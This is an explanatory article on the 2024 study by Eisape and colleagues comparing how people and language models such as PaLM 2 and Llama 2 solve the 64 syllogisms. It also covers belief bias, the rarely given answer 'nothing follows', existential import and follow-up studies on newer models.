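# Syllogistic reasoning in humans and language models: the 2024 study by Eisape, Dasgupta and coauthors

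## What is a syllogism, and how do people get it wrong?

A syllogism is an argument from two premises that share a term. From "all bakers are artists" and "some bakers are chemists", it follows that some artists are chemists. Aristotle began the logical analysis of such arguments, and psychologists have studied how people handle them for over a century, as Khemlani and Johnson-Laird note in *Theories of the Syllogism*. That long record makes syllogisms a convenient test for language models, which are programs that learn to predict text from very large collections of it. Most of that text was written by people, who make logical errors in regular ways. A model that predicts it well might therefore reproduce those errors, or it might learn enough sound reasoning from the same text to overcome them.

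Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) investigated which of these happens in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*. They gave models, mainly Google's PaLM 2 family, the same kinds of syllogism that psychologists had given to people, and compared the answers. The larger PaLM 2 models were right more often than people but shared some of their biases. The paper came out as a preprint in 2023, and the version published in 2024 corrects a sampling bug that had slightly altered the first results.

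Six people wrote the 2024 study. Tiwalayo Eisape of MIT, then a student researcher at Google Research, led the project with Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Tal Linzen. Eisape also ran the experiments and wrote the text with help from the others. Ishita Dasgupta of Google DeepMind helped with framing, analysis and ideas for experiments, and she and van Steenkiste gave technical guidance and engineering help. MH Tessler and Fei Sha also worked on framing and analysis. Because the paper is joint work, it is not a statement of Dasgupta's personal views.

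### The 64 forms

Each premise of a syllogism connects two terms with one of four quantifiers, which logicians label A ("all"), I ("some"), E ("no") and O ("some are not"). B is the term that both premises share, and A and C are the terms that appear once each. Using the letter A for both a quantifier and a term is confusing but standard. Below, A is artists, B is bakers and C is chemists.

Each premise can mention its two terms in either order, so a pair of premises has four possible variable orderings, traditionally called "figures".

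| Ordering | First premise | Second premise | Example with "all" in both premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A-B | B-C | All artists are bakers, all bakers are chemists |
| 2 | B-A | C-B | All bakers are artists, all chemists are bakers |
| 3 | A-B | C-B | All artists are bakers, all chemists are bakers |
| 4 | B-A | B-C | All bakers are artists, all bakers are chemists |

Each of the two premises can have any of four quantifiers, and the terms can be in any of four orderings, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 syllogisms. Each syllogism has a code with two letters for the quantifiers and a number for the ordering. The opening example about bakers is AI4. The numbering of the orderings varies between sources. For example, Suurmeijer, Filip and Venhuizen, in *Probabilities in language and the world*, put an argument with the order A-B, C-B in the second figure, but that order is number 3 in the table.

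A conclusion is valid when it must be true whenever the premises are true. In AI4, at least one baker is a chemist by the second premise, and that baker is an artist by the first, so some artist must be a chemist. To show that a conclusion is invalid, one only needs to imagine a single situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. In AI1, all artists are bakers and some bakers are chemists. It doesn't follow that some artists are chemists, though it may seem to, because the bakers who are chemists might all be people who are not artists.

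Any syllogism has eight candidate conclusions, since each of the four quantifiers can run from A to C or from C to A. At least one of these is valid for 27 of the 64 syllogisms, and a few syllogisms have as many as four valid conclusions. For example, EA3 (no artists are bakers, all chemists are bakers) implies that no artists are chemists and no chemists are artists, as well as the weaker statements that some artists are not chemists and some chemists are not artists. The other 37 syllogisms have no valid conclusion, so the correct response is "nothing follows".

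### EA1, worked through

The premises of EA1 are "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists". Most people conclude that no artists are chemists, but this doesn't follow. Suppose there are only two people, one who is a baker and a chemist but not an artist, and another who is an artist and a chemist but not a baker. Both premises are true, because the only artist is not a baker and the only baker is a chemist. But the conclusion is false, because the artist is also a chemist.

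The valid conclusion is "some chemists are not artists". Any baker is a chemist by the second premise and is not an artist by the first, so at least one chemist is not an artist. The alternative "some artists are not chemists" does not follow, because the only artist in the two-person world is a chemist.

The proof began with "pick any baker", which requires at least one baker to exist. Modern predicate logic does not guarantee this. It treats "all bakers are chemists" as true when there are no bakers, because there is no baker who isn't a chemist. If the only person in the world were an artist and a chemist but not a baker, both premises of EA1 would be true under that reading, but "some chemists are not artists" would be false. Traditional logic rules out such cases by assuming that "all B are C" implies at least one B exists, an assumption called existential import. Psychologists who study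 syllogisms generally use the traditional notion of validity, as CogSci Summaries explains.

Without existential import, five of the 27 syllogisms (EA1, AE2, AA4, AE4 and EA4) would have no valid conclusion, leaving 22. A person who answered "nothing follows" to EA1 could therefore defend that answer by citing a modern logic textbook. The usual human answer, "no artists are chemists", is invalid with or without existential import.

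### What people do

The human answers in the comparison come from an online experiment reported in *When Does a Reasoner Respond* (Ragni, Dames and colleagues, 2019). Participants saw all 64 syllogisms and, for each, chose one of the eight possible conclusions or "nothing follows". The researchers recruited 204 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and kept 139 for analysis. Nearly all of those they dropped had solved 12 or fewer problems, which they could have done by guessing. The human baseline therefore somewhat overstates how well people did, since it leaves out about a third of the participants.

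Even so, participants answered correctly only 38.7% of the time overall. They got 42.1% right on the 27 syllogisms that have a valid conclusion and 36.5% right on the 37 that have none. Eisape and colleagues put human accuracy on the 27 at roughly 50%, probably because they treated "nothing follows" responses differently. People wrongly gave that response to these 27 syllogisms about 17% of the time, and without those responses, about 51% of the remaining answers are correct.

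People are also reluctant to say that nothing follows. It was the right answer to 58% of the problems, but participants chose it only 29% of the time. They varied widely, and eight never chose it. Ragni and colleagues suggest that some people see this answer as admitting defeat. In support of this, participants gave it more often as the experiment went on, as if an initial aversion were fading. The increase was about the same whether or not a valid conclusion existed, so practice does not seem to have simply made people more logical.

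People are also biased by the order of the terms. After premises in ordering 1 (A-B, B-C) they favour conclusions that run from A to C, and after premises in ordering 2 (B-A, C-B) they favour conclusions that run from C to A. Philip Johnson-Laird and Mark Steedman described this ordering effect in 1978, and psychologists usually call it the figural effect. The preference is harmless when conclusions in both directions are valid. For example, "some artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists" imply both that some artists are chemists and that some chemists are artists. The preference causes errors in EA1, where ordering 1 inclines people toward a conclusion that runs from artists to chemists, but the only valid conclusion runs from chemists to artists.

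This may be part of the reason why EA1 is so hard. In the data of Ragni and colleagues, only 3% of responses to it were correct. More unusually, most people gave the same wrong answer, "no artists are chemists". On most difficult syllogisms, people choose different wrong conclusions, as one would expect if they were unsure. Psychologists call a syllogism like EA1, on which most people give the same wrong answer, a syllogistic fallacy.

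People also tend to give one particular wrong answer to AA4. Its premises might be "all beekeepers are architects" and "all beekeepers are chemists". In the results that Khemlani and Johnson-Laird collected from earlier experiments, 49% of participants concluded that all architects are chemists and only 16% gave a valid answer, such as "some architects are chemists". In both examples, the popular error repeats a quantifier from the premises. Some theories hold that people choose the conclusion's quantifier only by looking at the quantifiers of the premises. But Ragni and colleagues point out that these theories cannot explain why anybody answers "nothing follows". There are at least a dozen competing theories of the syllogism. Eisape and colleagues apply one of them, the Mental Models theory, to language models. According to this theory, people imagine a few individuals who fit the premises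 and draw a conclusion from them.

### When beliefs interfere

The errors so far come from an argument's form and can arise whatever its terms mean. People also let the truth of a conclusion influence their judgment of whether it follows, which is called the content effect, or belief bias. *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) demonstrated it in three experiments. According to Futility Closet's *Logic and Belief* (2015), participants accepted believable conclusions 92% of the time, whether or not they were valid. They accepted unbelievable conclusions 46% of the time when valid and 8% of the time when invalid. People seem to check the argument at least some of the time when they find its conclusion unbelievable, but mostly not when they find it believable.

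Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models do the same in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning*, using Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The published version, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), added human participants and four more models: two sizes of PaLM 2, a version of PaLM 2 further trained to follow instructions, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Eisape and colleagues name the 2022 preprint as the closest study to their own.

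It used three tasks. The easiest was to draw a simple inference from a comparison: if puddles are bigger than seas, are seas bigger or smaller than puddles? The second was to judge whether a syllogism was valid. The third was the Wason selection task, in which people must decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. Suppose four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The right cards are D and 7, but most people choose D and 3. They do much better when the rule is familiar, such as one about who may drink alcohol.

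For the first two tasks, the researchers kept the logical structure fixed and changed only the words, so that the correct conclusion agreed with common belief, contradicted it, or used invented words such as "kleegs" and "feps". They wrote the syllogisms themselves, in case the standard examples were in the models' training data. The set contained 48 problems with a believable conclusion and 48 with an unbelievable one, and half of each were valid. The Wason problems used realistic rules, arbitrary rules, or rules made of nonsense words. In the first round, 625 people in the United Kingdom answered one question from each task. Another 360 took part later and were offered a cash bonus for solving the Wason problem.

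Belief made a large difference for both people and models on the syllogisms, but no significant difference on the comparisons, which both nearly always got right. Regression tables in a later preprint by Dasgupta and colleagues allow a rough calculation of accuracy. Guessing would give 50%, since the only possible answers were "valid" and "invalid".

| Model | Accuracy when belief and logic agree | Accuracy when they conflict |
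|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 75% | 44% |
| PaLM 2-M | 85% | 27% |
| Flan-PaLM 2 | 92% | 50% |

PaLM 2-M, the medium-sized model, did far worse than chance when belief and logic conflicted, which suggests that it was mostly responding to how plausible the conclusion was. Flan-PaLM 2, the instruction-trained version of the larger model, was better overall but still lost more than 40 points. People showed the same bias. They were more sensitive to validity when the conclusion was unbelievable, as Evans and colleagues had found, and so were the larger models. Syllogisms that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the models, even after Lampinen and colleagues controlled for belief and validity. Several newer Gemini models gave similar results.

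People and models differed more clearly on the Wason task. Participants as a group did no better than chance, which is one in six when one must choose exactly two cards. Only the slowest, who spent more than 80 seconds, did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. Their estimated accuracy, based on the regression, was about 38% on a typical realistic rule and 16% on an arbitrary one. The large models were generally more accurate than people and made different mistakes, but they also did better with realistic rules.

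Some of these results depend heavily on how the question is asked, and also on how the answers are scored. In the 2022 preprint, Chinchilla was at or below chance on the comparison task whenever the right answer contradicted belief. It was nearly always right after the researchers added instructions and showed it both answer options, to match what human participants saw. The researchers scored the models by comparing the probabilities they assigned to "valid" and "invalid", rather than by reading their written answers, and corrected for how likely each phrase was to begin with. Without that correction, several models labeled every syllogism valid. The models that still varied their answers showed the usual content effect, so the direction of the finding seems secure even if the exact percentages are not.

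Lampinen and colleagues offer two possible explanations for a model's bias toward believable conclusions. The model could copy the faulty inferences of the people who wrote its training text. Or it could develop the bias independently, because most of the statements it has to predict are believable, and expecting believable conclusions helps it predict them. The same expectation would serve people well in ordinary life. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the researchers propose changing the training data to find out which features produce the bias.

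Eisape and colleagues wanted to study the effects of form, so they tried to remove the influence of belief. They filled each of the 64 syllogisms with 30 sets of three occupations or pastimes that had no obvious connection, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers, which made 1,920 problems. Few people have a strong opinion on whether some hunters are swimmers, so a wrong answer is unlikely to come from prior belief about the conclusion. The design also includes forms that the earlier study by Dasgupta and colleagues left out. That study avoided "some are not" statements because negation complicates the behaviour of both people and models, but the valid conclusion of EA1 can't be expressed without them.

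## How often do language models get syllogisms right?

Eisape and colleagues tested four sizes of Google's PaLM 2 (XXS, XS, S and L) and three sizes of Llama 2, Meta's family of downloadable models (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters). All seven models had been trained only to predict text, without the further training that makes a chatbot give the kind of answers people prefer.

### The test

The models received each of the 1,920 problems as a separate prompt. Each prompt began with an instruction to choose the conclusion that necessarily follows, or "nothing follows" if none does. It then listed the nine options, in random order because models can favour an answer for its place in a list, followed by the two premises. It ended with "Let's think this through, step by step", a technique called chain-of-thought prompting that gets a model to write out some reasoning before it answers. The researchers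 thought that written reasoning might also be closer to what people do in an experiment. The models got no solved examples, whereas the human participants had a short training phase.

The model then wrote 30 responses to each problem, each up to 75 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, or roughly 55 English words. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, to 0.5, so the responses could differ. A program searched each response for the exact wording of one of the nine options, ignoring capitalization, and discarded any response that contained none. The most frequent option became the model's answer. Any valid conclusion counted as correct, so EA3 had four correct answers and EA1 had only one.

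Exact matching depends on how the options are worded. In the prompts printed in the paper's appendix, one option is "some are chemists not artists", where one would expect "some chemists are not artists". The researchers do not say whether the models received that wording. If the models did, exact matching could miss the correct answer to EA1.

The researchers also used PaLM 2 XS to check whether the details of the method mattered. They tried temperatures of 0.25 and 0.75, output limits of 50 and 100 tokens, and three other prompts, including one ending with "Think logically" and another with no such request. The results were broadly similar. Accuracy was moderately higher with the main prompt than with the others, and it rose slightly when the model could write more. The researchers lacked the computing power to repeat these checks systematically on every model size. They could not run them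 on Llama 2, so they call the Llama results preliminary.

### Accuracy on the 27 syllogisms with a valid conclusion

Most of the reported results cover only the 27 syllogisms that have a valid conclusion. People got about 50% of these right, by the researchers' count, while the best model, PaLM 2 S, got about 75%. PaLM 2 L, the largest model, also did better than people but slightly worse than PaLM 2 S. Random guessing would be right about 22% of the time, because 48 of the 216 options for these syllogisms are valid conclusions (leaving out "nothing follows").

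These averages combine very different results on individual syllogisms. The models did well on IE4, for example, which has premises such as "some bakers are artists" and "no bakers are chemists". The only valid conclusion is "some artists are not chemists", because any baker who is an artist is an artist who isn't a chemist. The proof is short, but human accuracy on IE4 was barely above chance. PaLM 2 S and L were both far more accurate.

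Accuracy on EA1 was very low for every size of PaLM 2, and it fell as the models grew, even though the larger models were better at syllogisms in general. EA1 was one of several syllogisms on which every size did badly, so the errors of the best model, which got about a quarter of all problems wrong, were not spread evenly across the syllogisms.

Llama 2 was about as accurate as people on average, and larger versions did modestly better. But it got different syllogisms right than people did. For example, it had trouble with IA1 ("some artists are bakers, all bakers are chemists"), which is among the easiest for people. In the earlier experiments that Khemlani and Johnson-Laird collected, 88% of participants solved it. Llama 2 also did well on some syllogisms that people find hard. Similar average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model reasons as people do.

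### The answer the models almost never gave

On the other 37 syllogisms, where "nothing follows" is correct, the models almost never gave that answer, even though every prompt listed it as an option, so their accuracy was close to 0%. People avoid this answer too, but participants in the study by Ragni and colleagues still got 36.5% of these syllogisms right.

This qualifies the claim that the larger models were right more often than people. A model that solves 75% of the 27 syllogisms with a valid conclusion and none of the 37 without one gets about 32% of all 64 right. The human participants averaged 38.7%. So the best PaLM 2 model beat people at finding valid conclusions, but did somewhat worse than them on the full set with this prompt.

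One alternative prompt, meant to fix the problem, included a longer explanation near the end that sometimes no conclusion is valid and the right output is then "nothing follows". But the researchers report its accuracy only for the 27 syllogisms with valid conclusions, so it is unclear how much it helped with the rest.

They also tried two methods in which the model writes nothing. Instead, the researchers read off the probability it assigns to a given answer. To correct for how common each phrase is to begin with, they used a mutual-information score, which compares the probability of an answer *c* after the prompt with its probability after no prompt at all:

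score(*c*) = log P(*c* | prompt) − log P(*c* | empty prompt)

The first method applied this score to all nine options at once and picked the highest. It was substantially less accurate than the other approaches. The second broke the problem into eight yes-or-no questions. For each one, the researchers gave the model the premises and one conclusion, asked whether the conclusion was valid, and compared the scores for the words "valid" and "invalid".

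Suppose, hypothetically, that "valid" has a probability of 6% after the prompt and 4% without it, while "invalid" has 1% after the prompt and 0.5% without it. The prompt makes "valid" 1.5 times as likely and "invalid" twice as likely. The researchers' formula turns these ratios into a probability of validity of 1.5 / (1.5 + 2), or about 43%. This is below 50%, so the conclusion fails, even though "valid" was the more likely word. If none of the eight conclusions got above 50%, the researchers recorded the model's answer as "nothing follows". Otherwise, they took the conclusion with the highest probability.

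This was the only method that produced "nothing follows" for a substantial share of the syllogisms, and its answers correlated best with people's answers. It was less accurate than chain-of-thought prompting on the 27 syllogisms with a valid conclusion.

The models' near-zero score therefore can't be taken as a measure of what they could distinguish. The same models did much better on the 37 when they judged conclusions one at a time and never had to produce the words "nothing follows". The yes-or-no result also needs some caution, because a model that leaned toward "invalid" whatever the premises would do well on the 37 without understanding any logic, though it would do worse on the 27. Neither method was best on both sets, so an accuracy figure from either prompt alone would have been misleading. The nine-option prompt has the advantage of being closest to the task that people did.

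### Can training fix it?

Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners*, looked more closely at this missing answer. They adapted the same prompt for twelve open models, which were several sizes of Pythia (a family of small research models), Llama 2 and Llama 3. Their scoring was more lenient, since a model could list more than one conclusion and was right if at least one was valid. They also used related terms, such as Siamese cats, cats and felines, so that the premises were true.

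None of the twelve models reached human accuracy on the 37 syllogisms without a valid conclusion. The instruction-tuned version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 came closest, with 32.5% right, against 41% for people in the experiments that Khemlani and Johnson-Laird collected. Instruction tuning raised this score in all five pairs of models that the researchers compared, but in four of them it lowered accuracy on the 27 syllogisms with a valid conclusion. The near-zero result for PaLM 2 may therefore be partly due to the choice to test models without instruction tuning.

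The researchers then tried to teach the task to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, first by putting five solved examples in the prompt and then by fine-tuning (further training that changes the model itself).

| Llama 3 8B | 27 with a valid conclusion | 37 without |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | 70.7% | 0.8% |
| Step-by-step prompt, instruction-tuned version | 78.1% | 30.3% |
| Five examples of other syllogisms | 67.5% | 1.9% |
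| Five examples of the same syllogism | 77.2% | 1.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 94.9% | 97.1% |

The fourth row has the strangest result. The examples had the same form as the test problem and differed only in their words, so when no conclusion followed from the premises, all five examples ended with "nothing follows". The model almost never gave that answer, even though it only had to copy it from the examples.

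Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest an explanation from the psychology of reasoning, the Atmosphere theory, which dates from the 1930s. According to this theory, people pick a conclusion that resembles the premises. If either premise is negative, the conclusion is negative, and if either premise is about "some", so is the conclusion. The rule never gives "nothing follows" as an answer. For EA1, whose premises use "no" and "all", it gives "no artists are chemists" or "no chemists are artists", and the first is the error people usually make.

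The theory fits the untrained Llama 3 8B well. It predicts 83% of the model's wrong conclusions on the 37 syllogisms with no valid conclusion. On the 27 that have one, it predicts 63% of the wrong conclusions and 92% of the correct ones. Random choices would agree with the rule about a quarter of the time, since it allows two of the eight possible conclusions for any syllogism. The match does not prove that the model applies such a rule internally, and the researchers present the idea as a conjecture. The rule would explain why a model can find most of the valid conclusions and still fail almost completely when there is none.

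Fine-tuning solved most of the problem. The researchers trained the models on syllogisms about made-up words for up to 100 rounds, with one new example of each of the 64 forms in every round. Afterwards, Llama 3 8B was nearly perfect on both groups. It also no longer did worse when a valid conclusion was unbelievable, whereas before fine-tuning it had scored 18 points lower in those cases. Even Pythia, with 1.4 billion parameters, got over 90% on both groups.

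The lenient marking raised Pythia's score considerably, though. After fine-tuning, about 74% of its answers contradicted themselves, mostly because it listed "nothing follows" next to an actual conclusion. When the researchers counted only the first conclusion in each answer, Pythia's accuracy on the 27 syllogisms dropped to 63%. Llama 3 hardly ever contradicted itself and scored 81% by the stricter count.

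It is also unclear what the models learned. All 64 forms were in the training data, so a model could do well on the test by memorising the answer to each one. To test whether the skill extended to longer arguments, Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced a premise like "all artists are bakers" with a chain, such as "all artists are dancers" and "all dancers are bakers". Llama 3's accuracy fell from 99% with two premises to 94% with three and 85% with four. Pythia's fell from 83% to 54%. Both still did much better than without fine-tuning, but a reasoner who had learned the rules would have little trouble with an extra link. The researchers could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching, and in later slides Bernardi concludes that such models "do not generalize systematically".

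### Which logic the answer key uses

All of these scores depend on an answer key that assumes existential import, meaning that every term applies to something. Bertolazzi and colleagues state this assumption, and their count of 27 also depends on allowing conclusions from A to C or from C to A.

Without the first assumption, only 22 syllogisms have valid conclusions. The five that drop out, including EA1, have only "all" and "no" in their premises, but all their valid conclusions begin with "some" and so assert that something exists. Of the 22 that still have valid conclusions, 16 have a premise with "some" or "some are not", which establishes that the individual required for the conclusion exists. The remaining six (AA1, AA2, AE1, AE3, EA2 and EA3) have a valid conclusion with "all" or "no".

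According to Lander University's *Introduction to Logic*, most contemporary logicians think one shouldn't assume that a class has members without independent evidence, since science often reasons about things that don't exist, such as frictionless planes. A model that followed this view on EA1 would answer "nothing follows", which is wrong according to the answer key. PaLM 2 can't have lost many points this way because it hardly ever gave that answer, but the issue is more pressing for newer models.

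In *A Syllogistic Probe*, Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested which of the two readings language models follow. They started from the 24 valid forms in traditional textbooks. Textbooks list 24 forms rather than 27 because they count each conclusion separately and fix the order of the premises. The 27 premise pairs have 48 valid conclusions, which include each textbook form twice, once for each premise order. Of the 24 forms, 15 are valid on either reading and nine need existential import.

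The researchers filled the 24 forms with 200 sets of terms, in English and Chinese, making 9,600 problems. In half of the sets, the subject of the conclusion was something that does not exist. The models had to judge whether each argument was valid. A model that follows traditional logic should accept all 24 forms, and one that follows modern logic should accept only 15. The table gives results for English problems about things that exist.

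| Model | Arguments accepted | Agreement with modern logic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.1% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking version | 64.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 100% |

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, followed the modern reading in 100% of cases, in both languages and whether or not the subject existed. Many smaller models accepted nearly every argument. The test can't show whether these models follow the traditional reading, because every argument in it is valid by traditional standards. A model that always answered "valid" would get a perfect traditional score, and the smallest Qwen model did. A perfect modern score is more informative, since a model can only get one by accepting some forms and rejecting others.

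The two versions of Qwen3-8B are the same size, but the thinking version was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. That training seems to have moved it most of the way to the modern reading. Adding "Let's think step by step" to an ordinary model's prompt had a much smaller effect. Some of the shift also came from the wording of the question. The main prompt asked the models whether the terms were empty sets and told them to keep that in mind, which favors the modern reading. Without this hint, most models agreed with modern logic less often. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview switched readings according to the subject matter. In English, it agreed with modern logic 99% of the time when the subject existed and only 64% when it did not, even though the traditional assumption is false in the second case.

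A benchmark that uses the traditional answer key would therefore penalise GPT-5 for a consistent and defensible policy. On EA1, that policy leads to "nothing follows", not to "no artists are chemists", which is wrong on both readings.

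## Do larger models reason more like people or less?

A model can resemble people in how often it is right, how it distributes its answers over the eight possible conclusions, or which specific biases it shows. The larger PaLM 2 models were less like people in accuracy, because they solved more of the 27 syllogisms that have a valid conclusion. Eisape and colleagues found no clear sign that larger models were less like people in the other two respects. On one bias, the syllogistic fallacies, the larger models were more like people.

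### How the answers are spread

People and models can be similarly accurate but give very different answers, so the researchers also compared how often they chose each conclusion. For each of the 27 syllogisms, they calculated the proportion of people's answers that went to each of the eight conclusions, and did the same for each model. This gave 216 proportions for people and 216 for each model. They then calculated the correlation between people's proportions and each model's, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

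PaLM 2 S, the second-largest model, had the highest correlation with people. The researchers also included an "oracle", an imaginary perfect logician that picks at random from the valid conclusions. It matches people less well because people are often wrong. On EA1, for example, the oracle always answers "some chemists are not artists", which only 3% of people chose.

The model that best matched people was therefore also the most accurate. This can happen if a model improves on some syllogisms but shares people's errors on others. In the invented example below, each of two syllogisms has one valid answer and one popular error, and nobody chooses the other six conclusions.

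| | Syllogism 1: valid answer | Syllogism 1: popular error | Syllogism 2: valid answer | Syllogism 2: popular error | Average accuracy | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 50% | 10% | 90% | 30% | 1 |
| Model | 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 50% | 0.88 |
| Perfect logician | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.26 |

The model beats people on the first syllogism but makes their usual mistake on the second, so it is more accurate than they are, yet its answers still correlate strongly with theirs. Eisape and colleagues explain the PaLM 2 results in a similar way. The balance between avoiding human mistakes and repeating them varies by syllogism, and on IE2 ("some bakers are artists, no chemists are bakers") they found that larger models matched people less well than smaller ones.

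The human proportions reflect disagreement among 139 people who each answered once, while a model's proportions come from one system that answered many times with different terms. A model could therefore match the average person closely without reasoning like any individual.

### The order of the terms

The researchers measured the ordering effect as |P(A-C) − P(C-A)|, where P(A-C) is the proportion of conclusions that run from A to C. Suppose 70% of the answers to syllogisms in ordering 1 run from artists to chemists and 30% from chemists to artists. The effect is then 0.4, while a reasoner who used both directions equally would score 0. The absolute value doesn't show which direction is preferred, so one also has to check which proportion is larger.

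All four PaLM 2 models leaned the same way as people, toward A-C conclusions in ordering 1 and C-A conclusions in ordering 2. They leaned somewhat more strongly than people, with no clear trend by model size.

Logic alone would not produce the preference that people and models show for A-C conclusions in ordering 1. Six syllogisms in this ordering have a valid conclusion, and a reasoner who picked at random from the valid conclusions to each would choose the C-A direction about 56% of the time.

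Indirect evidence suggests a similar effect in later models. Ando and Mineshima (2026), in *Do Diagrams Help Large Language Models Reason?*, gave 285 syllogisms to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini. The models had to decide whether the premises implied a given conclusion, contradicted it, or did neither. They could not choose the direction of the conclusion, but it could still affect their accuracy. In the traditional first figure, the conclusion runs in the direction people prefer, and in the fourth it runs the other way. On problems in plain English, Claude's accuracy was 91% in the first figure and 83% in the fourth, while GPT-4o-mini's was 89% and 59%.

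The gap was much smaller for the stronger model. But the figures may also have differed in other ways, such as the share of problems where the right answer was "neither", the type both models got wrong most often. Claude scored lowest on the second figure, at 80%.

### Shared fallacies

To find the syllogistic fallacies, where most people agree on the same wrong answer, Eisape and colleagues measured how spread out the answers were, using entropy:

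H = −Σ p ln p

Here *p* is the proportion of answers that gave a particular conclusion, and the sum is over all the conclusions. Entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and about 2.08 when the answers are spread evenly over eight conclusions. If 80% give one answer and 20% give another, it is 0.50.

People's accuracy tends to fall as entropy rises. The researchers fitted a straight line to this relationship and measured each syllogism's residual, its distance from the line. A fallacy falls far below the line because people mostly agree on a wrong answer, and the line predicts high accuracy when people agree. If the line predicted 80% accuracy for EA1 (an invented figure), the actual 3% would put it 77 points below.

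The three syllogisms that were the largest outliers for people were also outliers for the PaLM 2 models. Across all 27 syllogisms, the correlation between the residuals of people and models grew with model size. The drop in accuracy on EA1 in larger models fits this trend. Eisape and colleagues suggest that this drop may be an example of inverse scaling, where larger models do worse on a task.

One possible cause of the EA1 error is conversion, which means reading "all bakers are chemists" as also meaning "all chemists are bakers". This turns EA1 into EA3, from which "no artists are chemists" does follow. Ando and Mineshima marked the problems in their set where a conversion would make an invalid conclusion look valid. On the plain English versions, GPT-4o-mini got 53% of these right and 70% of the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 84% and 85%, so conversion hardly affected the stronger model's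 accuracy. The evidence is thin, since the percentages imply that there were only 19 conversion problems, but it points in the opposite direction from the PaLM 2 trend.

The results for Llama 2 do not support that trend either. Its answers correlated less with people's than PaLM 2's did, and the larger versions answered, if anything, slightly less like people. The tendency for larger models to match human fallacies more closely may therefore be specific to PaLM 2.

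### What the corrected version changed

The first version of the paper, from November 2023, claimed that models became both more accurate and more human-like as they grew. After the researchers fixed the sampling bug, some of the trends were no longer clear.

| Result | November 2023 | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy on the 27 syllogisms | About 80% | About 75% |
| Most accurate model | PaLM 2 L, the largest | PaLM 2 S |
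| Correlation with human answers | Rises with size | Highest for PaLM 2 S, no clear trend |
| Ordering effect | Same direction as people, grows with size | Same direction as people, no clear trend |
| Match with human fallacies | Grows with size | Grows with size |

In the corrected results, the larger models still outperform people on these 27 syllogisms, and every PaLM 2 model still shows the ordering effect. Of the three comparisons with people, only the fallacy result still shows a clear trend with model size, and it comes from four models in one family. The published paper's discussion and one of its appendices still describe larger models as more human-like overall, which the corrected results do not clearly support.

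### Belief bias in later models

Eisape and colleagues chose unrelated terms to keep belief out of their test, so their results can't show whether belief bias changes as models improve. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) investigated this in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, using 14 models and 160 syllogisms. They started with 40 syllogisms and made three variants of each: one with nonsense words such as "blargs" and "zimons", one with the premises in reverse order, and one with both changes. The models had to answer "correct" if the conclusion followed and "incorrect" if it did not.

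The researchers measured belief bias as a model's accuracy on problems where belief and logic agreed minus its accuracy on problems where they conflicted. The difference averaged 10.8 points and was positive for 12 of the 14 models. More accurate models tended to show less bias (rank correlation −0.57). The table gives examples, with differences calculated before rounding.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Belief and logic agree | Belief and logic conflict | Difference |
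|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5% | 99.2% | 98.4% | +0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3% | 100.0% | 98.6% | +1.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8% | 99.7% | 91.8% | +7.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8% | 85.3% | 53.6% | +31.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4% | 61.7% | 75.4% | −13.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2% | 82.0% | 35.2% | +46.9 |

Model size predicted accuracy poorly. GPT-OSS-20B, with 20 billion parameters, got almost every answer right, while Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, got almost a third wrong. Poddar and colleagues conclude that architecture and training matter more than the number of parameters.

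Some of the measured bias probably has nothing to do with belief. The researchers classed nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, which put 122 of the 160 problems in that group. A program that answered "incorrect" every time would therefore score 78% where belief and logic supposedly agreed and 26% where they conflicted, an apparent bias of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B came close to doing this, since it accepted only 16% of the valid arguments. Gemma 3 27B instead accepted 93% of the valid arguments but also many invalid ones, which may explain its reversed bias.

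The link between accuracy and bias is also partly arithmetic, because a model that makes almost no errors cannot have a large gap in accuracy between two kinds of problem. But four of the best models got at least 97.5% of the conflicting problems right, so the believability of a conclusion had very little influence on their answers. Poddar and colleagues did not test people on the same problems, but the human bias in earlier experiments was far larger. On this measure, the best models of 2025 were much less like people than the weaker ones.

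### Fewer errors, but more human ones

Whether a stronger model reasons more like people can depend on whether one counts its human-like errors or measures their share of all its errors. Suppose one model makes 100 errors, of which 30 are common human mistakes, and a stronger model makes 40 errors, of which 20 are common human mistakes. The stronger model makes fewer human-like errors, but their share is 50% rather than 30%.

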